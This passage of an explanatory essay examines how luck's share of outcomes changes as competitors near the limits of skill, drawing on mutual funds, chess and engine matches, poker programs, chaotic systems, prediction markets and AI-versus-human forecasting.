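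Success also attracts money, which makes it harder to repeat. A manager with $10 million can buy a small underpriced company without much effect on its price, but one with $10 billion cannot. In a 2004 model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, investors keep adding money to a good fund until it no longer beats the index after fees.

Suppose that manager A could beat the index by 5 percentage points with a very small fund, and manager B by 3. Each manager's advantage shrinks by 1 percentage point for every $100 million under management, and both charge a fee of 1 per cent.

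| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess return of a very small fund | 5% | 3% |
| Size at which investors stop adding money | $400 million | $200 million |
| Excess return before the fee | 1% | 1% |
| Excess return after the fee | 0% | 0% |
| Value added per year | $4 million | $2 million |

Someone who compared the two funds' returns would find no difference in skill, and luck would decide which did better in any year. But A takes twice as much money from the market as B. While investors are still moving their money, ranking funds by return can be misleading, since a more skilled large fund can underperform a less skilled small one, as Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor note.

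Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, measured skill in dollars by multiplying a fund's excess return before fees by the money it manages. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, but this figure is sensitive to the details of the calculation, and a draft by Berk and van Binsbergen (2013) put it at about $2 million. Differences between funds lasted for as long as ten years, and managers who earned more in fees later performed better. This persistence suggests that managers still differ in skill and that luck alone does not separate them.

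Fama and French reject the Berk and Green model, which predicts that funds earn an excess return of zero after costs. They found that most funds earn less. The model also implies that active investors as a whole earn a positive excess return before costs, which equilibrium accounting rules out. Funds could still gain at other investors' expense, but Fama and French found no sign that they do so in the aggregate.

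According to Cochrane and Moskowitz, Berk and van Binsbergen reply that the benchmark is too demanding. It ignores trading costs, and investors in the 1970s neither knew about some of its strategies nor had a way to buy them. When Berk and van Binsbergen replaced it with investments that people could have bought, the average fund's excess return after fees rose to about zero. Fama and French's data start in 1984, which weakens the point about the 1970s. Fama and French also found that the total costs of efficient index funds were close to their published expenses, so trading costs probably don't explain much of the shortfall, except perhaps for strategies that buy recent winners.

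The main idea holds even if the return is not exactly zero. Cochrane and Moskowitz suspect that money flows into funds faster than real information about skill arrives. If so, investors reward lucky managers as well as skilled ones and may make a fund too large for its manager's ability. The fund would then underperform after fees, as Fama and French observed, and its return would understate the manager's skill even more. Its size would also be a less reliable sign of skill than the model implies.

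### Which parts of the paradox hold for funds

Luck clearly accounts for most of the differences between funds' returns. It is much less certain that luck's share has grown because managers became more alike in skill. Testing that would require estimating the spread of true alpha in an early and a late period, adjusted for benchmark copying and for how widely stock returns varied.

Fama and French come closest to such a comparison. They ran their simulation on 1975–2002 as well as 1984–2006, using a benchmark that also accounted for buying recent winners. After expenses, the real fund at the 95th percentile beat its simulated counterpart in 68 per cent of runs for the earlier period but only 24 per cent for the later one. They suggest that skilled managers may have lost their advantage or left for hedge funds, or that many mediocre newcomers made them harder to detect. They also warn that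 the older data are less reliable, and the two periods share 19 years.

There is better evidence that competition removes returns than that managers' skills have converged. If skills had converged, it would hardly matter whom a fund company employed. But when competition and inflows of money remove a skilled manager's returns, the manager is still valuable to the company, which collects fees on a larger fund.

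Neither case gives savers a reliable excess return. Swedroe reports that the 2024 edition of SPIVA, a regular comparison of active funds with indexes, found that 94 per cent of American share funds had trailed a broad market index over 20 years. That figure measures returns after costs, so many of those funds may have had skilled managers.

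## Chess and poker: what near-perfect players produce

A fund's results mix two kinds of chance. Managers misjudge companies, and prices move for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Better managers would misjudge less, but the unforeseeable price movements would remain. Chess and poker come close to separating the two. Chess has no dice or cards, so nearly all the luck comes from the players' inconsistency and mistakes, and it shrinks as they improve. Poker adds the luck of the shuffle, which stays the same however well anyone plays.

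Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, two perfect players would draw every game. Two perfect poker players would have equal expected winnings, but one would nearly always be ahead through luck alone.

### Draws among the best human players

Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world chess champion, wrote that correct play by both sides ought to end in a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75 per cent of the 20 games in his own 1886 title match had a winner, compared with less than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. The article attributes the difference to skill, since modern players make far fewer mistakes.

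Among today's players, draws are also more common at higher ratings. Lichess' *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a 2026 analysis of ten years of slow games, finds that players rated about 2600 draw around 60 per cent of their games with each other, rising to 67 per cent at 2750, which is close to the top. ChessBase (2017) counted a lower share, 53 per cent, in about 78,000 games since 1970 between players who were both rated above 2600.

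Upsets also become rarer as ratings rise. A 2600 player with White draws about 45 per cent of games against a 2500 player, while a 2750 player with White draws about 50 per cent against a 2650 player. Because the rating gap is the same, White's expected score in both pairings is about 0.685 points by the formula that Lichess uses. White must therefore lose about 9 per cent of games in the first pairing and about 6.5 per cent in the second.

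The draw rate is only a rough measure of accuracy. Lichess points out that the best players spend much more time preparing openings, and players can also agree to a draw when neither wants to take a risk.

Chess comes first in rankings of games by skill, but that ranking depends on including players of widely varying ability. Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024), in *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking for Popular Card & Board Games*, score games by how much experience and earlier results improve a player's win rate, and place chess above rummy, ludo and the card game Teen Patti. However, none of their predictors was statistically significant for results in a single elite tournament of 14 players. That is too few players to prove anything, but closely matched players would produce this result.

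### Fewer mistakes, fewer winners

A simple model shows what happens to a match as mistakes disappear. Suppose Anna and Boris play a match of 100 games, and Boris makes a losing mistake in twice as many games as Anna. If exactly one of them makes such a mistake in a game, the other wins. Otherwise the game is a draw.

| Games with a losing mistake (Anna, Boris) | Drawn games | Anna wins the match | Match is tied | Boris wins the match |
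|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 74% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 1%, 2% | 97% | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| 0.1%, 0.2% | 99.7% | 17% | 76% | 8% |

When both players cut their mistakes to a tenth, Boris's chance of winning the match rises from 2 to 18 per cent. Anna's average advantage per game falls to a tenth, but the noise in a game falls only to about a third, so luck's share of the variance rises. A single mistake can now settle the match. If both players cut their mistakes to a tenth again, Boris's chance falls, because in most matches every game is drawn.

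Random variation in the players' own play can therefore produce the paradox only for a while, because the improvement that makes the players hard to separate also removes the mistakes that would let the weaker one win.

### Correspondence chess with engines

Correspondence players have days to choose each move and may consult chess engines, programs far stronger than any human. Their results are very close to the last row of the table. In *Not all draws are the same*, the correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025) put the share of draws at around 98 per cent in many tournaments. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024, and 54 per cent of its games had finished by August 2026. All of them were draws, according to Tani (2026) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Games that finish early may be the least contested, so the remaining games could still produce a winner.

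Winning margins used to be much larger. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th, which ended in 2018, with three wins and 13 draws. A correspondence player can now win on the board only by proving a top engine wrong, which *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion* compares to squeezing water from stones.

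Other wins have little to do with chess. A player who exceeds the time limit loses automatically under the rules on ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*. In the 32nd final, one player lost games although the engine Stockfish rated the final positions as even. A contributor to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, an online discussion that includes scot and Relyea, suspected special circumstances.

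The most striking case is the 33rd final. Dronov died on 7 December 2023, having drawn six of his 16 games with ten still unfinished. Later that month, Jouni, Williamson and Blass (2023) noted in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that nine wins had appeared in the results. Ten players eventually shared the title. They were probably the ten opponents who still had a game against Dronov, and they won because his death gave each of them a full point. If so, his death decided the world championship because the players had made almost no mistakes that could decide it.

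One response is to score draws more finely. Nickel organised a test tournament of 13 players using a system devised by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a draw scores 3–1 in favour of the player with more material, and a draw with equal material scores 2–2. The system can separate players whose advantages are real but too small to win. A reader objected that material is a poor guide to who stands better, and that players would avoid sacrifices and become even more cautious.

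### Why engine organisers impose openings

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) has the same difficulty. Its final, the Superfinal, is a 100-game match between the season's two best engines. If the engines chose their own openings, most games would probably end in draws and give little evidence of which engine was better. The organisers therefore impose openings that favour one side, and the engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefits overall. The African Chess Confederation explains in a report on the 2022 Superfinal that engines had improved so much that only heavily biased openings could separate them.

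The table uses match results from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Superfinal | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 14 (2018–19) | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| Season 20 (2020–21) | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| Season 23 (2022) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| Season 25 (2023) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
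| Season 28 (2025) | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| Season 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Draws fell from 81 to 36 while the engines improved, the opposite of the human trend. Weaker challengers cannot explain this, because Stockfish would then have lost fewer games, and it lost more than twice as many. The likely cause is the organisers' choice of openings, so engine draw rates reflect that choice as well as the engines' accuracy. In the 2025 premier division, which selects the finalists, the draw rate was 59.4 per cent. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 premier division statistics* (2025) notes that the engines had almost no freedom to choose their openings there either.

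An opening can also be too biased. If the side it favors always wins, each engine wins once and the pair of games is level. We can count how often this happened in the 2025 match from My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Stockfish came out ahead in 19 of the 50 pairs and Leela in 5. Of the 26 level pairs, 10 consisted of two draws and 16 of one win each, so more than half of the 57 decisive games cancelled out.

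The remaining 24 pairs were enough to identify the better engine. If the two had been equally strong, Stockfish would have won at least 19 of them only about once in 300 matches. Luck still played a small part. Leela lost one game on time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug, and Stockfish won both games of that pair.

### Skill and luck among human poker players

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player receives two private cards and shares up to five more with the table. Players bet several times as the shared cards appear. The big blind, a forced opening bet, is the unit for measuring wins and losses.

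Levitt and Miles (2014), in *The Role of Skill versus Luck in Poker*, compared the returns of players identified beforehand as highly skilled with everyone else's at the 2010 World Series of Poker, a set of large tournaments. The skilled players earned an average of over 30 per cent on their entry fees, while the others lost about 15 per cent. Yet when Levitt and Miles paired a skilled player with another entrant in the same tournament, the skilled player finished higher only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of the prize money goes to a few top places, so a slightly better chance of reaching them can raise average returns a lot.

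In *Beyond Chance?*, the economists Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder use hundreds of millions of observations from online poker games to estimate that skill dominates chance after about 1,500 hands. If that means skill then accounts for half the variance in results, the standard deviation of luck in a single hand is about 39 times the standard deviation of skill among players. If the players' skill varied half as much, it would take about 6,000 hands for skill to matter as much as luck.

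### Poker programs and the hands they needed

Bowling and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, calculated a nearly perfect strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program repeatedly played against itself and shifted towards the choices that would have done better. Even the best counter-strategy would win, on average, less than one thousandth of a big blind per hand against the resulting strategy.

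To show how small that is, Bowling and colleagues imagined an opponent who used the best counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour. Luck moves the result of a typical hand by about 5 big blinds. Over those 61 million hands, the average result would have a standard error of 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.0006 big blinds. The opponent's advantage would be less than twice that, so a lifetime of play would not reliably show that the program was imperfect.

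Even if two poker players were perfect, one would still get ahead by luck. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, the lead after a million hands would have a standard deviation of 5 × √1,000,000, or 5,000 big blinds. The lead tends to grow as they keep playing.

No-limit hold'em, in which players may bet everything they have, has far more possible situations, and luck affects its results much more. Several programs have still beaten professionals at it, by different margins.

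| Program | Opponents | Hands | Average win per hand, in big blinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2016) | 33 professionals, one at a time | About 45,000 | 0.49 |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 leading professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 0.147 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 5 professionals at the same table | 10,000 | 0.048 |

Raw poker results can be misleading, as the records of DeepStack's opponents show. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) lists them all. The player with the best average completed only 32 hands, and the player with the worst completed only 7. Martin Sturc won an average of 0.51 big blinds per hand over 3,001 hands, but luck gave that average a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.57, so even that many hands were too few to rule out luck as the explanation.

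The organisers of the Libratus match reduced luck by dealing the same cards twice. While one professional held the stronger hand against the program, another held the weaker one in a separate room. This is much like playing a chess opening twice with sides swapped, but the two deals can still play out differently if the betting differs.

AIVAT, a method by Burch and colleagues (2018), goes further. After each card, it estimates how much the hand is now worth and compares this with the average over all the cards that could have come. The difference is the luck of that card, and the method subtracts it from the player's result. It does the same for the program's own random choices, since the program's strategy is known. These corrections average zero over many hands, so even poor estimates do not favour either side, but better estimates remove more noise.

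In the DeepStack match, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85 per cent, so the same conclusion needed only about 1/44 as many hands (0.15²). After the correction, Sturc's apparent win became an estimated loss of 0.07 big blinds per hand, with a margin of error of 0.12. He probably played at close to break-even and was dealt good cards.

Pluribus could not have shown its advantage in 10,000 hands without such a correction. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reports a standard error of 0.025 big blinds per hand even with AIVAT, so Pluribus's win rate was slightly less than two standard errors above zero. That is reasonable evidence that it was better than its opponents, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

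### Language models at the poker table

In October 2025, nine general-purpose language models played each other in PokerBattle, an online no-limit hold'em event of about 3,800 hands with a $20 big blind. OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of about $36,700, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about $33,600. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000.

The leaders were only about 150 big blinds apart. If luck has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, a typical figure for a full table, it typically moves a player's total by about 620 big blinds over 3,800 hands. The event is fairly good evidence that o3 could beat that group as a whole, but almost no evidence that it was better than Claude. Llama 4's loss of 5,000 big blinds is too large for luck to explain, so the players were far from equal in skill.

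In February 2026, Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added two-player no-limit hold'em to Game Arena, where language models compete in public. Two-player games are noisier, and the standard deviation in the DeepStack data was around 20 big blinds per hand. A model with a true advantage of 0.05 big blinds per hand would need about 640,000 hands to lead by two standard errors. A correction as effective as AIVAT was for DeepStack would reduce that to about 14,500 hands.

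### Skill, chance and cycles

Some of the variation in results comes from the cycles that Gilbert and Wells described, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These cycles are called non-transitive, and their effect is separate from differences in skill and the luck of the cards. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Cloud and Laber built a simple game with skill, chance and a cycle so they could measure each.

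Each player picks a number from 1 to n, where a higher number stands for greater skill, and also plays rock, paper or scissors. The winner at rock-paper-scissors gets a bonus of c points, and the player with the higher total wins the game. In a fraction α of games, a coin toss decides the result instead. This fraction is like the luck parameter that Jerdee and Newman estimated for sports.

Cloud and Laber assume that players choose at random. They divide the variance of results into the part explained by the two numbers, the additional part explained by the coin, and a remainder, which here comes from the rock-paper-scissors cycle. The table shows what their formulas give for three versions of the game, where reducing n narrows the spread of skill.

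| Numbers available | No coin, no bonus | Coin decides 20% of games, no bonus | Coin decides 20% of games, bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100% skill | 63% skill, 37% chance | 36% skill, 30% chance, 34% cycle |
| 1 or 2 | 100% skill | 53% skill, 47% chance | 4% skill, 24% chance, 72% cycle |
| Only 1 | Every game is a draw | 100% chance | 27% chance, 73% cycle |

The first version is an idealised chess in which skill explains all the variance in results until the players are identical, when there is no variance. Adding the coin produces the paradox of skill, because chance accounts for a growing share of the variance as the players become closer in skill. With the bonus, most of the variance among equal players comes from their choices of rock, paper or scissors.

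Cloud and Laber warn that their chance component does not measure all luck. Rock-paper-scissors has no dice or cards, so its chance component is zero, yet a careful player chooses at random and can then only hope for a good result. Their analysis of the DeepStack match also leaves out the luck in players' random choices. They estimated the average profit from a given set of cards if the players replayed it many times, and found that the cards typically explained only 0 to 2 per cent of the variance in a hand's profit.

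AIVAT removed about 98 per cent of the variance in the same match by correcting for the cards and DeepStack's random choices. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Cloud and Laber average over all the ways the players might bet, while AIVAT values each card in the pot they actually built. A lucky last card matters far more when both players have bet everything than when the pot is small. Cloud and Laber also used a neural network to predict the average profit, and if it missed some of the pattern, the cards would look less important than they were. Their abstract's statement that the cards have "little influence" on each hand is therefore easy to misread.

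Poker and rock-paper-scissors players keep making random choices however much they practise, because a predictable player is easy to beat. The paradox of skill therefore depends less on where the randomness comes from than on whether it remains as players improve. It remains in poker, so luck decides more and more as players approach perfection. In chess, better play removes it. Luck's share may rise for a time, but near-perfect players eventually draw every game unless the organisers unbalance the game or something outside it affects the result.

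## Noise that no skill removes: where it is large and where it is small

In poker, the shuffle fixes how much luck remains between two perfect players. Outside games it is much harder to tell how much would remain, because a forecast can fail for two reasons. The forecaster may have missed something that a better one would have noticed, or the outcome may have depended on something no one could have known beforehand. The second reason is irreducible noise, the uncertainty that would remain for a forecaster of any ability, given the available measurements. The amount of irreducible noise therefore depends on what can be measured. A coin toss is irreducible for a person calling it across a table, but perhaps not for a machine that films the coin leaving the thumb.

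Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of how predictable a process is, separates three quantities: the irreducible uncertainty, the reducible uncertainty, and the data, expertise and computation needed to reduce it. Suppose people try to guess the next symbol in three streams of heads and tails. The first comes from a fair coin, the second alternates, and the third comes from a computer's random-number generator, which looks as irregular as the coin but follows a formula from a secret starting number. Nobody can guess the coin better than anyone else, and everybody soon guesses the alternating stream perfectly. Good guessers outperform bad ones only on the generator, because all its uncertainty is reducible but very hard to reduce. Archaeology is a little like the generator, since establishing one fact about the distant past can take enormous expertise.

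Competitors can end up close in skill for opposite reasons. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that there may be little room to improve on human ability because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well.

### Pinball and the weather

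The clearest case of a low skill ceiling comes from chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how fast they grow on a simplified pinball table with no slope or friction. Three disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among them.

Let b be the distance between the ball's path and a parallel line through the centre of the disk. The ball hits the disk at a point where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, and b = R sin θ. Now send a second ball along a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It hits a point where the tilt differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so this difference in tilt turns the second path by twice as much, 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to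 the next disk, they are at least 2L × dθ apart:

new separation ≥ 2L × db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the centre might miss the disk.

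The same formula gives the value of better aim.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error exceeds the disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 2 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

A pinball player whose aim is ten million times finer can predict only ten more bounces. Heninger argues that nobody can go much further, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle applies at atomic scale, and fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. A superintelligence with better cameras might still predict the eighth bounce better than people can. Good human players instead gain their advantage by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming for ramps where its path is predictable.

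Weather behaves similarly. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere have steadily improved at forecasting the first few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from historical records for the same place. If errors doubled every two days, for example, halving the initial measurement error would add only two days of useful forecasts, and adding ten days would require measurements 32 times as precise.

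A forecast can also fail because the model of the atmosphere is wrong. Machine-learning models trained on past weather could reduce this error, but they cannot recover details that no instrument recorded. If they extend useful forecasts from ten days to two weeks, which meteorologists usually give as the limit, they will have removed some reducible uncertainty. It would take useful forecasts well beyond two weeks, made from the measurements that exist now, to show that the limit itself was too low.

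Chaos often leaves the long-run odds intact. New York has rain or snow on about 121 days a year, so a forecaster who gives a 33 per cent chance every day is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 33 per cent chance happen 33 per cent of the time. But that forecaster cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) use this example in *Prediction Without Markets* to distinguish the two abilities. Beyond the limit of predictability, forecasters can still compete on calibration, but none can keep an advantage for long because they can all use the historical record.

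### What makes a tweet spread

Nobody has equations for a crowd like the ones physicists can write for a pinball table. One alternative is to collect as much data as possible and see where the forecasts stop improving. Martin and colleagues, whose formula F = 1 − R² links luck to the error of a perfect forecaster, did this with 852 million tweets from February 2015. Each linked to one of 100 popular English-language websites, and the task was to predict how often other users would retweet it. Their best method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on the first three weeks of the month and tested it on the last week.

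| Information given to the model | Variance in retweets explained |
|---|---|
| The content of the link (website, subject, time of posting) | Close to 0 |
| Content, plus how earlier tweets of the same link had done | Below 5% |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | Almost 20% |
| Facts about the user, plus how the user's earlier tweets had done | 42%, or up to 48% for tweets with complete data |

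Adding everything else Martin and colleagues knew made no appreciable difference, and the user's past success alone predicted almost as well as the full model. They infer that most of the remaining half is probably randomness in how tweets spread. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because all their information was of a similar kind and didn't include what else was in the news that hour or which well-connected people were online.

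They then built a simulated Twitter with 7 million users. Each user who shared a product passed it on to an average of R₀ others, so R₀ served as the product's quality. They ran 1,000 separate cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of quality. Differences among the 1,000 cascades for the same combination could come only from chance, so they limited how much a forecaster with perfect knowledge could explain.

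When every product had the same quality, at a level that matched real cascades, that forecaster could explain 93 per cent of the variance from knowing only who had started each cascade. When quality averaged 0.20 and varied by 15 per cent between products, the limit fell to 60 per cent, because the best products' outcomes were the hardest to predict. Small errors in estimating quality also made predictions much worse. With identical products and an R₀ of 0.3, a forecaster could explain 80 per cent of the variance if its estimates of quality were typically off by 20 per cent, but less than 60 per cent if they were off by 30 per cent.

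The simulation shows only that half the variance could be irreducible, because its limit of 60 per cent depends on an assumed spread of quality that nobody has measured on Twitter. The result also depends on how success is measured. Fewer than 3 per cent of the real cascades involved retweets by ten or more users, so a few enormous ones dominate the variance. A forecaster who only had to predict the order of magnitude might do much better.

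### Football scores and film openings

Prediction markets allow a similar test with money at stake. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so its price is a forecast. The day before the 2008 American presidential election, a contract on Barack Obama winning cost 92 cents, which implied a 92 per cent chance.

Goel and colleagues asked how much better markets predict outcomes than very simple models do. For American football, their simple model used only home advantage and the two teams' recent records. For films, it used the number of cinema screens and the number of web searches in the week before the opening. Each baseline ignored the differences between individual games or films. The errors are from their study, and the shares of variance are calculated from those errors.

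| Method | Typical error in a football game's winning margin | Variance explained | Typical error in a film's opening revenue (log scale) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.5 points | 0% | 1.90 | 0% |
| Simple model | 13.7 points | 11% | 0.69 | 87% |
| Market | 13.3 points | 16% | 0.65 | 88% |

The market's error is only 3 per cent smaller than the simple model's for football and 6 per cent smaller for films, and Goel and colleagues conclude that there may be severe limits to prediction. In both fields, good forecasters differ little from one another and the simple model nearly matches them, but only football outcomes are mostly unpredictable. The best football forecasters leave 84 per cent of the variance unexplained. Much of the uncertainty about films is easy to remove, because two publicly available numbers explain nearly as much as a market with thousands of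 traders.

The film forecasts had an advantage because they were made just before the opening. By then the studio had already decided how many screens each film should get, so the simple model indirectly used the studio's forecast. The irreducible noise would surely have been larger a year earlier.

### Is there room above the best human forecasters?

In 2026 these old results became part of a dispute about AI. AI systems were catching up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. If the best people are already near the limit, AI forecasters should stop at about the same level. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think "irreducible error" is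 high there and people are close to the limit.

Daniel Reeves, who worked on the football study, agrees about forecasting, though he expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. He argues that a game between two top teams is roughly a coin toss, and that even a superintelligence could do little better than the simplest rule of thumb. A footnote weakens this claim considerably by limiting it to the next couple of years and adding that "maybe all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence.

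Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a poor guide because its organisers work to make it unpredictable. They use salary caps and player drafts to even out the talent, since nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. He compares Brier scores in their usual form, the average squared error, so lower is better; MacKay's version put a minus sign in front. Answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.25. Markets cut this by 0.04 for football games, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, cut it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions, about three times the reduction that the football figures would suggest is possible.

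This shows that world events are more predictable than football, but it doesn't show that a lot of reducible uncertainty remains. Many geopolitical questions are easy. Anybody can improve on a 50 per cent forecast for Alexander's example, whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month. The professionals' remaining squared error is about 0.12, and we don't know how much of it a better forecaster could remove.

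Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams and repeated the comparison for the 37 per cent of games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the simple model's was 13.5, so the gap stayed small. But even those games took place in a league designed to keep its teams close in ability.

A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the comparison with weather. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. In a simple chaotic system, greater precision usually adds a few days to the forecasting horizon rather than multiplying it by five. Regular forecasters may have been making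 avoidable mistakes, such as overreacting to the news, but in that case much of their uncertainty was reducible.

### Alexander's three estimates

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts that a limit exists and tries to estimate it. On the scale he uses, an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores about 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, at 40 to 50. He then makes three guesses at the score of the best possible AI, each based on an earlier advance.

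| The AI's gain over the best people matches | Best possible score | Average forecast for events that happen, when the market says 50% | Remaining variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gain of markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 8% |
| Samotsvety's gain over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 12% |
| The gain of chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% | 24% |

The last column is this report's calculation from Alexander's forecasts, assuming that the AI is well calibrated and that the events it is asked about happen half the time. Under these assumptions, an AI that gives an average probability of 54 per cent to events that happen must give an average of 46 per cent to events that don't. The difference between the two averages, 8 per cent, is the share of variance explained.

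The AI could average 54 per cent by giving half the events a 64 per cent chance and the other half 36 per cent, and being right about those odds. A trader who could do that against a market price of 50 cents would soon be rich. Even so, on Alexander's most generous estimate, the best possible forecaster would leave 76 per cent of the variance in such questions to chance.

The estimates are fragile. The first takes its gain partly from football, which Alexander dismissed as unrepresentative. The second relies on a score of 50 inferred from Samotsvety's own track-record page, but a reviewer told Alexander that 40 was more realistic in messy conditions. With a score of 40, Samotsvety's lead over the professionals would shrink from 15 points to 5, and the estimate would fall from 65 to 45.

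A deeper problem with the chess estimate is that chess has no outside noise, meaning variation from the game or the world that does not shrink as competitors improve. Alexander reports that programs can now give top human players an advantage of about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to 3 and equates with three times Samotsvety's lead over professional forecasters. With a lead of 5 points, that would put the limit at about 55 instead of 85. But the gap between a champion and a perfect player in chess consists entirely of mistakes, so it cannot show how much error would remain for a forecaster who made no mistakes.

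Alexander calls the calculations napkin maths, says that they relied increasingly on AI inputs, and notes that the scale is logarithmic, so equal steps do not represent equal progress. He still sees about a 70 per cent chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best human ones. His estimates are best read as an argument that even a small improvement on the best forecasters could be valuable.

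### AI systems against human forecasters

The most careful comparison so far comes from a tournament for AI forecasters that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. On 99 questions, Metaculus compared the combined forecast of ten leading bots with that of ten professionals, whose forecasts it hid to prevent the bots from copying them. The bots finished slightly behind, with an average score of −1.25 and a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37, where 0 means equal accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

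The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems on questions about the future. By October 2025, the median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd on its leaderboard, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

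Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, when they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which forecast more accurately. The institute admits that its adjustment for the passage of time becomes less reliable each year, and it plans a new round with human forecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but this objection is sound. The company's claim that Metaculus's professionals lead the bots "by a large margin" no longer fits the spring results.

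Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. On ForecastBench, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had received. By August 2026, 442 of them had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

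Some evidence suggests that market prices have not yet reached the limit of forecasting skill. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the consensus of heavily traded markets, but averaging its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the price did not include. Much weaker evidence comes from Good Judgment, which reports that superforecasters gave a 100 per cent chance of an American interest-rate cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. A forecast of 100 per cent is better than one of 92 only if the true chance is above 96 per cent, and a single cut cannot establish that.

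AI traders have made money as well. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is not typical, but it suggests that some prices were wrong in ways that a quick and diligent trader could find. The trader told Alexander that he could not repeat it, because his system had already taken the easy money and others were now competing for the rest.

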